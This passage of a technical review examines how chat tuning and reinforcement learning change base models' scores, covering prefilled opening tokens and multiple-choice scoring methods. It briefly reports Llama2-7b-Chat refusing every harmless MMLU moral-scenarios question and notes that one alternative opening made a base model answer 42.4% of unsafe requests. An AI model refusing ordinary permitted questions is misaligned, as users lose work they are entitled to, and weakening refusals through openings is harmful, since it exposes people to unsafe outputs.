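Here $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training rewards the model for giving that text a high probability. A value of 27.8 worked for all three model sizes. With few-shot prompts, the SQuADv2 score rose from 52.0 back up to 69.9, level with GPT-3, and the DROP score recovered to 33.3. The zero-shot DROP score hardly recovered. Labellers liked the resulting model about as much as the one tuned without the pretraining text.

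Ouyang and colleagues also tried increasing the objective's existing penalty for moving away from a reference model. They tested this on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the pretrained model as the reference. Even at 100 times the usual weight, the penalty did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply lowered the reward. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts. Those prompts came from OpenAI's customers, seldom looked like reading tests, and covered a much narrower range of material than pretraining text.

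### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the same kind of comparison with a much stronger model, testing GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining, which is the first of the three claims about chat models.

Each prompt contained solved questions from a similar exam, with an explanation before every answer. The model then wrote its own explanation for the new question and chose a letter. This gave the base model a fair chance, because it could see what kind of answer was wanted and reason before choosing. A zero-shot comparison might have come out very differently.

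The two averages are nearly equal, but scores on individual exams changed a good deal. Thirteen went up after RLHF and fifteen went down, by 5.5 points on average. The table shows five of these exams, with each change converted into a number of questions. OpenAI marked the chemistry olympiad out of 60, and the other exam lengths are inferred from the published percentages and each exam's usual format.

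| Exam | Base model | RLHF model | Change in questions | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% | 5 more of 100 | 6.5 points |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | 4 more of 40 | 10.8 points |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% | 7 more of 60 | 9.0 points |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% | 3 fewer of 58 | 5.8 points |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | 8 fewer of 60 | 6.7 points |

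The standard error indicates how far a difference would typically vary by chance if the exam had contained other questions of the same kind. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The gain of 11.6 points in chemistry is 1.3 standard errors, and the changes on the LSAT, the GRE and the SAT are each less than one standard error. The fall in microeconomics is about two standard errors, but among 28 exams chance would produce one or two changes of that size. The formula treats the two models' answers as independent. Because they answered the same questions, the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, but calculating them would require question-by-question results, and OpenAI published only totals. OpenAI also ran each exam once, with some randomness in the explanations, so a second run would have given slightly different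 scores.

The average change is more reliable than the individual changes. Its standard error, estimated from the spread of the 28 changes, is about 1.3 points, so a general gain or loss of two points could have gone unnoticed, but one of five points is unlikely. The changes show no clear pattern by subject. Scores rose by more than 11 points on both chemistry exams, but in mathematics they rose by 12 points on the AMC 12 competition and fell by 9 on AP Calculus.

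OpenAI left out the free-response questions because it saw no fair way to compare the models on them. It had posed these questions as plain instructions, which suits a model trained to follow instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, which had no such training, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments instead. A low mark for such a response would be weak evidence about whether the model can write a story.

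Leaving these questions out was reasonable, but it limits the result. Multiple-choice questions with worked examples are about the easiest way to show a base model what to do, so chat tuning has the least to add there. Even with equal accuracy, tuning made GPT-4's stated probabilities less reliable, as a later section describes.

### Opposite results from open models

Two studies from 2025 compared open base models with their tuned versions on tests of knowledge, and reached opposite results.

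Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can accurately estimate how common things are in the US population. A typical question is "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?", with the options "A. yes" and "B. no". They calculated each estimate from the probabilities the model gave to the two letters. If A gets 0.01 and B gets 0.03, the estimate is that 25% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana. They averaged the estimates over both orders of the options and compared them with national surveys.

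The comparison of base and tuned models used 94 tasks, such as one on diabetes by age, sex and income. In all five model families, which included Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral, the tuned model did at least as well overall as the base model. After tuning, scores rose from zero on a number of tasks and fell on a few, mainly for DeepSeek and Gemma 3.

A rise from zero means less than it seems to, because of the scoring rule:

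$$\text{score}=100\times\max\left(1-\frac{\text{model's distance from the truth}}{\text{distance of an uninformed guess}},\;0\right)$$

The uninformed guess is either an even split between the options or a flat 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the true share. If the true share is 20%, a guess of 0% is 20 points off, so any estimate above 40% scores zero. A model that moves from 45% to 38% after tuning rises from zero to 10, while one that moves from 90% to 45% improves much more but stays at zero. If a base model starts at zero, the score also cannot show whether tuning made it worse. Even the best models averaged only 17 out of 100 on these tasks when the researchers read their answers from the letters. Plečko and colleagues concluded that tuning makes no substantial difference to this kind of knowledge.

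Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, tested models on continuing text rather than answering questions. They took sentences from research papers and cut each one off just before a technical term. One prompt ends "involved the use of an Experience", and the next word in the paper is "Replay", which completes the name of a reinforcement learning method, experience replay. They then recorded the true word's rank among all possible next tokens, where 1 means the model gave it the highest probability. To limit the effect of extreme cases, they dropped the highest and lowest fifth of the ranks before averaging.

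Sharma and colleagues tested six pairs of base and tuned models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on papers in artificial intelligence, social physics, population biology and economics. The base models generally did better. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did worse after tuning in all four fields, while Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B declined less and occasionally improved. The researchers interpret this as an alignment tax on knowledge of the field.

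The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because versions of Mistral 7B got opposite results in the two studies. Each test resembles the training of the type of model that did better on it. Instruction tuning trains a model to answer questions, including by picking a lettered option, while a base model may spread its probability over the letters for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of diabetes. Continuing a sentence from a research paper is the kind of task a model is trained on in pretraining. A chat model has since been trained on input with a user's message in that position, so it may rank other words higher even if it can explain experience replay when asked.

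Sharma and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They use ranks instead of probabilities because tuning makes models more confident, and a rank stays the same if all the probabilities become more extreme in the same way, though it does change if tuning alters which words are most likely in that position. They also acknowledge that chat models are not optimized for completing text. Neither study can therefore show on its own that tuning added or removed knowledge. A better test would present the same facts both as questions and as sentences to complete, with solved examples in each case. If the tuned model did worse than the pretrained one in both forms, a loss of knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

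### OLMo 3, stage by stage

Unlike most developers who release both a base model and a chat model, the Allen Institute for AI publishes scores for the steps in between. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two chat models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. Olmo 3 Think writes long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers more directly.

Each model went through three stages of chat tuning, starting with instruction tuning, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) and then reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. For Think, the better response in each pair came from a large model and the worse one from a very small model, so the training signal was the difference in quality between the two responses. During reinforcement learning, programs checked answers in mathematics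 and code, and another language model graded ordinary chat.

The table covers two tests of knowledge and two of reasoning. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and PopQA tests recall of single facts. BigBench-Hard has 23 varied reasoning tasks, and AIME is a mathematics competition for school students. The last column shows results for the final models, both from the updated 3.1 release.

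| Test | Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Instruct | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| MMLU | Think | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | Instruct | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| PopQA | Think | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | Instruct | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| BigBench-Hard | Think | 88.8 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Instruct | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
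| AIME 2025 | Think | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |

Instruct gained 50 points on AIME and 15 on BigBench-Hard between the first column and the last, but less than two on either knowledge test. Think started much higher on reasoning because its instruction-tuning data already contained long chains of reasoning written by other models. It still gained 12 points on AIME, while its PopQA score fell by two.

The same split appears within a single stage. After the first release, the team continued Think's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. AIME rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and a set of logic puzzles from 76.0 to 80.1. Knowledge scores barely changed, with MMLU up one point and PopQA down one, even though the team had dropped the KL penalty and nothing in the objective explicitly held the model near its starting point.

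PopQA scores rose with DPO and fell with reinforcement learning in both models and in their 7-billion-parameter versions. These changes are too large to be noise, since rerunning the test moves a PopQA score by only about 0.16 points. But a response counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, so a model that mentions more candidates has more chances of a match. The changes therefore don't necessarily mean that the models learned facts and then forgot them.

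The effect of instruction tuning is harder to measure because Ettinger and colleagues tested base models and chat models with separate suites. The base model scored 77.6 on BigBench-Hard, and Instruct scored 69.0 after instruction tuning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 43.8 to 74.4. The chat suite gives no solved examples and lets the model write up to 32,768 tokens, so some of the difference must come from the tests.

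The boundary between pretraining and chat tuning is also less clear than it was for GPT-3. Before any chat tuning, the OLMo team trained the base model on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, including instructions with responses and examples of step-by-step reasoning. The base model's average on mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7 after this training, then fell to 61.4 when the team trained it on long documents. Because the base model had already been trained on the kind of material used in chat tuning, saying that pretraining supplied its abilities is a weaker claim.

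One way to test whether the later gains in reasoning are new abilities is to give the model many attempts at each problem. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the model should solve more problems on the first try but no more than before when it gets many tries. Ettinger and colleagues compared Think before and after DPO on AIME problems, with up to 32 attempts at each. The model solved more of them after DPO even with the larger numbers of attempts, and they concluded that DPO had extended what it could solve. This suggests that tuning can do more than draw out existing abilities. But the model they started from was already instruction-tuned, so they didn't test the base model. A solution that never appears in 32 attempts might also appear in a thousand, or with a prompt that gets the base model to reason at length.

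## How two opening tokens bring a base model close to its trained version

A base model may be able to solve a problem and still get it wrong, because it starts with an answer instead of working one out. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues tried to change this by supplying only the first two tokens of each response. The model wrote the rest, with its weights unchanged. On one set of competition mathematics problems, two base models then matched versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers.

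### Choosing the opening

A response can be split into an opening $c$ and a continuation $y$. For a prompt $x$, the probability of the whole response is then

$$p(c,y\mid x)=p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

Training could improve a model's answers by changing how likely it is to start with the two opening tokens or what it tends to write after them. Supplying the opening, which researchers call *prefilling*, removes the first factor, so any remaining difference between two models must come from what they write next.

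Wang and colleagues looked for good openings without using any correct answers. They began with beam search, which builds up text one token at a time and keeps only the most probable candidates. This gave them the 20 likeliest openings of one or two tokens, averaged over 30 training problems. The model then wrote 16 responses to each problem after each opening, and they measured how much the final answers disagreed:

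$$H=-\sum_a \hat p_c(a\mid x)\,\log_2 \hat p_c(a\mid x)$$

Here $\hat p_c(a\mid x)$ is the share of the 16 responses that end in answer $a$. The entropy $H$ is 0 bits if all 16 agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers. The search picks the opening with the lowest average entropy.

For Olmo-3-7B, the smaller base model in the OLMo 3 family, the chosen opening was a full stop and blank line (a single token) followed by "Okay". The full stop is there because the last sentence of the prompt lacked one. Average entropy was 0.44 bits with this opening and 1.46 without it. Agreement between the model's answers worked well as a substitute for accuracy here, although a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. When the researchers scored 500 openings against the correct answers, the chosen one was within 1.1 points of the best.

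The search picked "Alright" and a comma for Qwen3-14B, a base model from Alibaba. The table shows the percentage of single responses that were correct. MATH-500 and AMC 23 are sets of competition math problems, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B base | With opening | RL version | Qwen3-14B base | With opening | RL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
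| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

The opening did about as well as RL in most rows. The main exception is Olmo on AIME 2024, the hardest test, where the opening provided only about half of RL's gain. The opening also lowered Qwen's programming score.

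Olmo scores low without the opening because it often starts immediately with the final line the prompt asks for, which begins with "Answer:". Asked how many students attend a school where 834 of them, or two-thirds, take music, it answered 1002 in five tokens. With the opening, it wrote 335 tokens of reasoning and reached the correct answer, 1251. Of 2,000 responses with nothing supplied, 29% began with the full stop and blank line anyway. Of those, 72% were correct, compared with 25% of the responses that began with a single line break.

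This makes it harder to show that training added an ability, because a base model can score far below what it is capable of even with a few-shot prompt. With four worked examples, Olmo-3-7B scored only 38.8% on MATH-500. Someone who tried only the ordinary zero-shot and few-shot prompts would have attributed a gain of more than 30 points to new ability from RL.

### What reinforcement learning changed

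If most of the gain comes from the opening, RL should have changed $p(c\mid x)$ more than $p(y\mid x,c)$. Wang and colleagues gave the base and RL models identical text and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position. The divergence peaked at the first two tokens and was small afterwards. RL raised the probability of the chosen opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B.

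They also swapped openings between the two Olmo models, this time defining the opening as everything up to two tokens past the first blank line. The base model scored 77.7% on MATH-500 when it continued the RL model's openings, slightly above the RL model's own 75.1%. The RL model scored 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, against 41.7% for the base model alone. The second result is weaker evidence than the first because a base response can give a short wrong answer before any blank line, which leaves the RL model little to improve.

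RL could also make a good opening depend on one particular prompt. A trained version of the larger Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% with the prompt used in its training but 54.3% with a different zero-shot prompt. Supplying a suitable opening raised the 54.3% to 92.4%. With that same zero-shot prompt and its own opening, the 32B base model, which had no RL, scored 91.5%.

The "Okay" opening lengthened Olmo-3-7B's average response from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but length alone does not explain the higher accuracy. Ten openings made with random tokens also led to longer responses, yet accuracy with them was only 27% to 47%. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, those with the "Okay" opening were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Sampling more responses could make up for a missing opening, but Olmo-3-7B needed a majority vote over nine ordinary responses, with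 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one response that began with "Okay".

### Turning "Chicken" into a reasoning cue

"Okay" contains no information about mathematics, so its effect presumably comes from the training texts that contain it. Many of those texts were in the data for *mid-training*, the extra training that OLMo's base model received before chat tuning. That data includes synthetic reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions written by other models, and 83% of these traces begin with "Okay".

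Because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and the intermediate models, Wang and colleagues could test whether this association causes the effect. Starting from the model before mid-training, they trained three copies on 10 billion tokens each, in the same order. The first copy received the original text. For the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. For the third, they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after each opening.

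| Mid-training text | Nothing supplied | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "chicken" in place of "okay" | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| The same, with "Okay," in place of "Question:" | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

After the original training, a response that started with "Chicken" invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit, it continued "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. In ordinary sentences, the model still used the word to mean a bird or a food. Accuracy is low throughout the table because these runs used a tenth of the usual mid-training. In a run with the full 100 billion tokens, responses starting with "Chicken" reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model.

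"Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the mid-training text, probably because it had already helped before that stage. It stopped working only when they gave it a new association, and the model then responded to it with an unrelated question. Frequency doesn't fully explain the effect either, since "Hmm" opens just 13 of about 149,000 traces but worked nearly as well as "Okay" in the original model.

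An instruction can work the same way. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training text, then put "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 17%, up from 6% without the edit and close to the 15% for "Think step by step". These scores are low, but they suggest that what looks like following an instruction is partly a learned association between a phrase and a kind of text.

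### Assistant-like text in a base model

The reasoning traces came from models such as QwQ and Gemini, which had already been through chat tuning or RL, so Olmo-3-7B had learned to predict the writing of AI assistants before anyone trained it to be one. The experiments are good evidence that much of the ability was present before RL, but weaker evidence that the model learned it from text written by people. When GPT-3 appeared, readers would naturally have taken "pretraining supplied the abilities" to mean that they came from human text.

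Both kinds of text seem to have contributed. The "Okay" opening already improved accuracy at the end of ordinary pretraining, and its advantage grew during mid-training. The researchers found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, an older base model from Meta. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 never rose above 2% without worked examples, and with worked examples every opening they tried lowered the score. They suggest that differences in reasoning-related training data could explain this.

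When a recent base model scores nearly as well as its chat version, interpreting the result requires knowing how much assistant-written text the base model was trained on. The label "base model" gives little indication of this, and outsiders can't find out if the developer keeps the training data secret.

### Learning when to take each step

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the opening tokens to full solutions written by models trained to reason. They averaged the models' internal activations over each sentence. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 types for each model, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each type, they found a vector that made the base model more likely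 to produce that kind of step when added to its activations.

They used these vectors to build a hybrid. The base model writes the response, and whenever the two models would choose different next tokens, the trained model's activations determine which vector to add. They measured success as the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{trained}-\text{base}}$$

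On GSM8K, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, its RL version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid closed 94% of the gap. Across four RL models and three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap, although they steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. When the researchers chose the type of step at random, the share of the gap closed fell below 30%. They conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps that the base model can already take.

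Recovery was much lower for *distilled* models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. The four distilled models averaged 8%, and including QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, raises the average to 11%. Venhoff and colleagues think imitation may teach models new kinds of step, though they acknowledge that their vectors might not capture the change. If they are right, this matters for chat models, because instruction tuning is also imitation.

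The hybrid that recovered 76% on average consults the trained model throughout its response, so it receives far more help than a base model given two tokens. Recovery also differed by model size. On the two sets of competition problems, it was at least 83% for the two smaller RL models but only 49% to 60% for those with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

### Harder problems and full chat tuning

On hard problems, the opening accounts for less of what RL adds. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. The base model solved 10.0% per attempt and its RL version 19.3%. Starting every response with "Alright" raised the base model to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Wang and colleagues' search had picked a different opening for this model, "To determine", so another opening might have done better.

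The researchers then let the base model write but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. In an average response of 6,200 tokens, that is about 250 substitutions, most of them long after the opening. So the two models can be very similar on average after the first two tokens, as Wang and colleagues found, and still differ at tokens that matter. Simple rules did not reproduce these choices. Forcing the word "Wait" where the RL model tended to write it cut accuracy to 4.5%.

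All three studies mostly compare against RL on mathematics, often applied directly to a base model. Full chat tuning produces much stronger models. On MATH-500, the fully tuned Olmo 3 7B models scored 92.1% (Instruct) and 96.5% (Think), compared with 77.9% for the base model with its two-token opening. On that test, the two tokens could therefore substitute for a short course of RL but not for full chat tuning.

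None of the three studies tested preference training for dialogue, where no program can check the answer. The nearest evidence is Wang and colleagues' small test of refusals. The opening that helped with mathematics also made Olmo-3-7B more selective about which requests it refused, and so more like its chat-tuned versions. When they used "Okay" with a comma instead of the original opening, which ended in a full stop and blank line, the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests, up from 0.2%. First tokens clearly affect refusals too, but the test does not measure whether a base model can answer follow-up questions or be useful over a long conversation.

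### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Even if most of RL's gain on familiar problems comes from drawing out existing abilities, training might still add new ones elsewhere. Much of the dispute goes back to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, who gave models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

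$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RL models did better when the number of attempts, $k$, was small, but base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On this evidence, RL makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, and may even narrow the range of problems it can solve.

How two models compare can depend heavily on the number of attempts. In the AIME experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the RL model was still 8.6 points ahead after 64 attempts, and the two models drew level, at about 61%, only after 256. The 32 attempts used to compare Olmo 3 Think before and after DPO may therefore have been too few.

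A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes hit the right one by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues that RL promotes correct reasoning.

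The best evidence that RL can add an ability comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue's *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. On new problems in that range, RL improved accuracy on the first attempt but not within 128 attempts (pass@128), much as Yue and colleagues had found. But when they used problems with 11 to 14 operations for RL, the models also improved on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model had almost never solved in 128 attempts. The largest improvement in pass@128 was 42%. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right too, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement.

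RL had this effect only on problems slightly beyond what pretraining covered. RL also failed to transfer the skill to a second type of story problem when pretraining contained none of that type, or only 0.1%, but 1% was enough for the skill to transfer.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) give the best reply in *Select and Improve*. They taught versions of a small model to solve artificial arithmetic problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. Each method suits one of two kinds of problem. They then applied RL with longer problems of both kinds. The model that had learned both methods rose above 95%, mainly because it learned to pick the right method for each problem. The forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%, and neither discovered the method it hadn't been taught.

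The two results are compatible, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that RL made a model better at carrying out a method it had already learned. For example, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts, but at 95% per step it succeeds more than a third of the time. This would look like a new ability when measured by pass@128, although the model could already take every step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this should count as a new capability, since RL combines simpler tasks the base model could already do into a complex solution it lacked.

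However, models don't automatically combine steps they have learned. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. RL on sequences of operations improved performance on both sequences and single operations, but RL on single operations barely helped with sequences. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that models could learn through RL to combine skills in new ways only if they had first learned each skill separately.

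The stronger claim, that RL can produce a method with no precedent in the earlier training data, has much less support. *OMEGA* (2025) tested it with math problems that require a different strategy from the training problems, and accuracy after RL stayed near zero in most cases. But these controlled experiments used small models and short training runs, so they can't rule out that the much longer RL used to train frontier models produces new methods.

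## Multiple-choice answers read from probabilities, from text and through a chat template

Researchers who score multiple-choice questions by probability usually compare only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the response. This works if the model gives its answer in the first token, but chat tuning often moves the answer later in the response.

### Why the first token used to be enough

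*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains why probability scoring suited earlier models. A fine-tuned BERT has one output for each permitted label, so it can't give any other answer. T5, a model that Google trained on many NLP tasks written out as text, had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with the option's label. GPT-3 could write anything, but it followed instructions so poorly that its text might contain no answer to extract.

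A chat model may instead start with "Sure" or "The correct answer is", or with "I cannot" if it declines. The old test code still returns the most probable letter. Suppose a chat model assigns these probabilities to the first token of its response (the numbers are invented):

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.900 |
| "The" | 0.090 |
| "C" | 0.005 |
| "A" | 0.003 |
| "B" | 0.001 |
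| "D" | 0.001 |

Probability scoring gives C. If the tester rescales the four letters to add up to 1, C gets 50% and A gets 30%, which looks like a normal, moderately confident answer. But the model itself writes "Sure! The correct option is A" and explains why. The probability that its response ends up choosing A is a sum over all the possible first tokens $t$:

$$P(\text{chooses A})=\sum_{t}P(t)\,P(\text{chooses A}\mid t)$$

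If 80% of the responses that start with "Sure" choose A, that opening alone adds 0.72 to the total for A. Responses that start with a bare "C" can add at most 0.005 to the total for C. Probability scoring therefore ranks the options using responses that start with a bare letter, which this model writes 1% of the time.

An option letter as the first token can also be misleading. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes responses like "I believe the answer is A", where the answer comes after the first token, from responses like "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is a valid option label but is used as an article.

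The probability a chat model gives to an opening may also have little to do with whether the answer that follows is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat model Gemma4-31B-it gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, but that forcing it to start with one of its less likely tokens hardly changed its accuracy. For the base version, less likely openings lowered accuracy.

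### How often the two methods disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter differs from the answer a chat model writes. In one example, the first-token probabilities favour C but the written answer is A. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, which is based on Pew Research Center surveys. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders and averaged the results.

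The table shows their MMLU results when the models were instructed to choose one option and "only give a single letter". The models received no solved examples.

| Chat model | Answers that differ | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
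| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Llama2-7b-Chat's first-token answer differed from its written answer on more than half of the questions, and its first-token score was 6.1 points lower than the score for its written answers. The claim that the old measurement methods still work is false for this model but nearly true for the Mistral models, at least if the researcher only wants to measure accuracy.

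The accuracy gap is much smaller than the rate of disagreement because questions that only the text gets right are partly offset by questions that only the first token gets right, and questions that both get wrong don't affect the gap. Llama2-7b-Chat's text answers scored 6.1 percentage points higher than its first-token answers. Mixtral's two scores are within half a point of each other, although one answer in eleven differs. Similar accuracy is therefore not enough to justify using first tokens to study individual answers, such as a model's opinion on gun control.

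On OpinionQA, the disagreement fell from 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 model to 13.3% for the largest. Wang, Ma and colleagues also compared four instructions. The loosest asked the model to select one option, the second was the single-letter instruction used for MMLU, and the third told the model to start its answer with a single letter. Disagreement was lower with the third instruction than with the loosest for every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, but it did not disappear.

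The fourth instruction included an example of the expected format, with placeholder options and the line "Answer: C". In five of the six models, this caused more disagreement than telling the model to start with a letter. Llama2-70b-Chat's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the third instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Changing the line to "Answer: A/B/C" shifted both kinds of answer towards A and B. Solved examples were the standard way to show GPT-3 what kind of answer to give, but here the example mostly changed which letter came first. It is unclear what a correct example would be for a question of opinion.

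### Extracting answers and counting refusals

Text scoring avoids this mismatch but needs a reliable way to extract the answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues labelled 2,070 responses to OpinionQA by hand and compared several ways of extracting the chosen option.

| Extraction method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching strings | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted without examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted with four examples | 72% |
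| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 80 labelled responses | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled responses | 99% |

A poor extractor could easily cause larger errors than reading the first token does. These two closely related papers both give Llama2-7b-Chat a first-token accuracy of 34.9 on MMLU, but one reports a text accuracy of 41.0 and the other 43.1. The difference must come from the responses or from how each paper extracted answers from them.

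Refusals are harder to deal with than extraction errors. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, apparently because its safety training made it treat them as sensitive. If refusals count as wrong, text scoring gives it zero on this subject. Probability scoring still picks the most probable letter for each question, and with four options, random letters would be right about a quarter of the time.

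Which number is better depends on the aim. Zero is too low as a measure of what the model knows about moral judgements, and it would be better to leave the subject out or use a prompt that the model doesn't refuse. But refusals should count if the score is meant to describe what users get. The choice matters even more for research on opinions. Llama2-7b-Chat refused up to 51.4% of the OpinionQA questions, and the first-token method would record an opinion for every question it declined to answer. It is safest to report the refusal rate separately, so that readers can recalculate the score either way.

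### Changing the order of the options

Earlier research had found that language models tend to choose certain letters, often "A", and change their answers when the options are reordered. Most of that research relied on first-token probabilities, so Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether written answers have the same weakness. They shuffled the options in MMLU questions and calculated the entropy of each model's answers, which is lower when the answers are more consistent.

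| Chat model | Answers that differ between methods | Entropy by first token | Entropy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The written answers were more stable than the first-token answers in the three models whose first tokens and texts often disagreed, and equally stable in Mistral. The pattern was much the same with typos and swapped words. So the scoring method caused some of the apparent preference for particular letters. The researchers also tried PriDe, which estimates a model's general preference for each letter and removes it from the probabilities. For the two models with more than 50% disagreement, the written answers were still less biased than the corrected probabilities.

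Gemma often began its response with "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Its accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% when answers were read from first-token probabilities and 50.8% when they were read from the text. Using the third token's probabilities instead made its answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than those read from the text.

Stability can also be misleading when a model refuses, because refusing a question in all ten orders is perfectly consistent even though the model never chose an answer. In the earlier OpinionQA experiment, Llama2-7b-Chat's written answers were far more consistent than its first tokens under every instruction, but the model refused about half the time. MMLU has fewer sensitive questions, so the results in the table are better evidence.

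### Newer models and longer prompts

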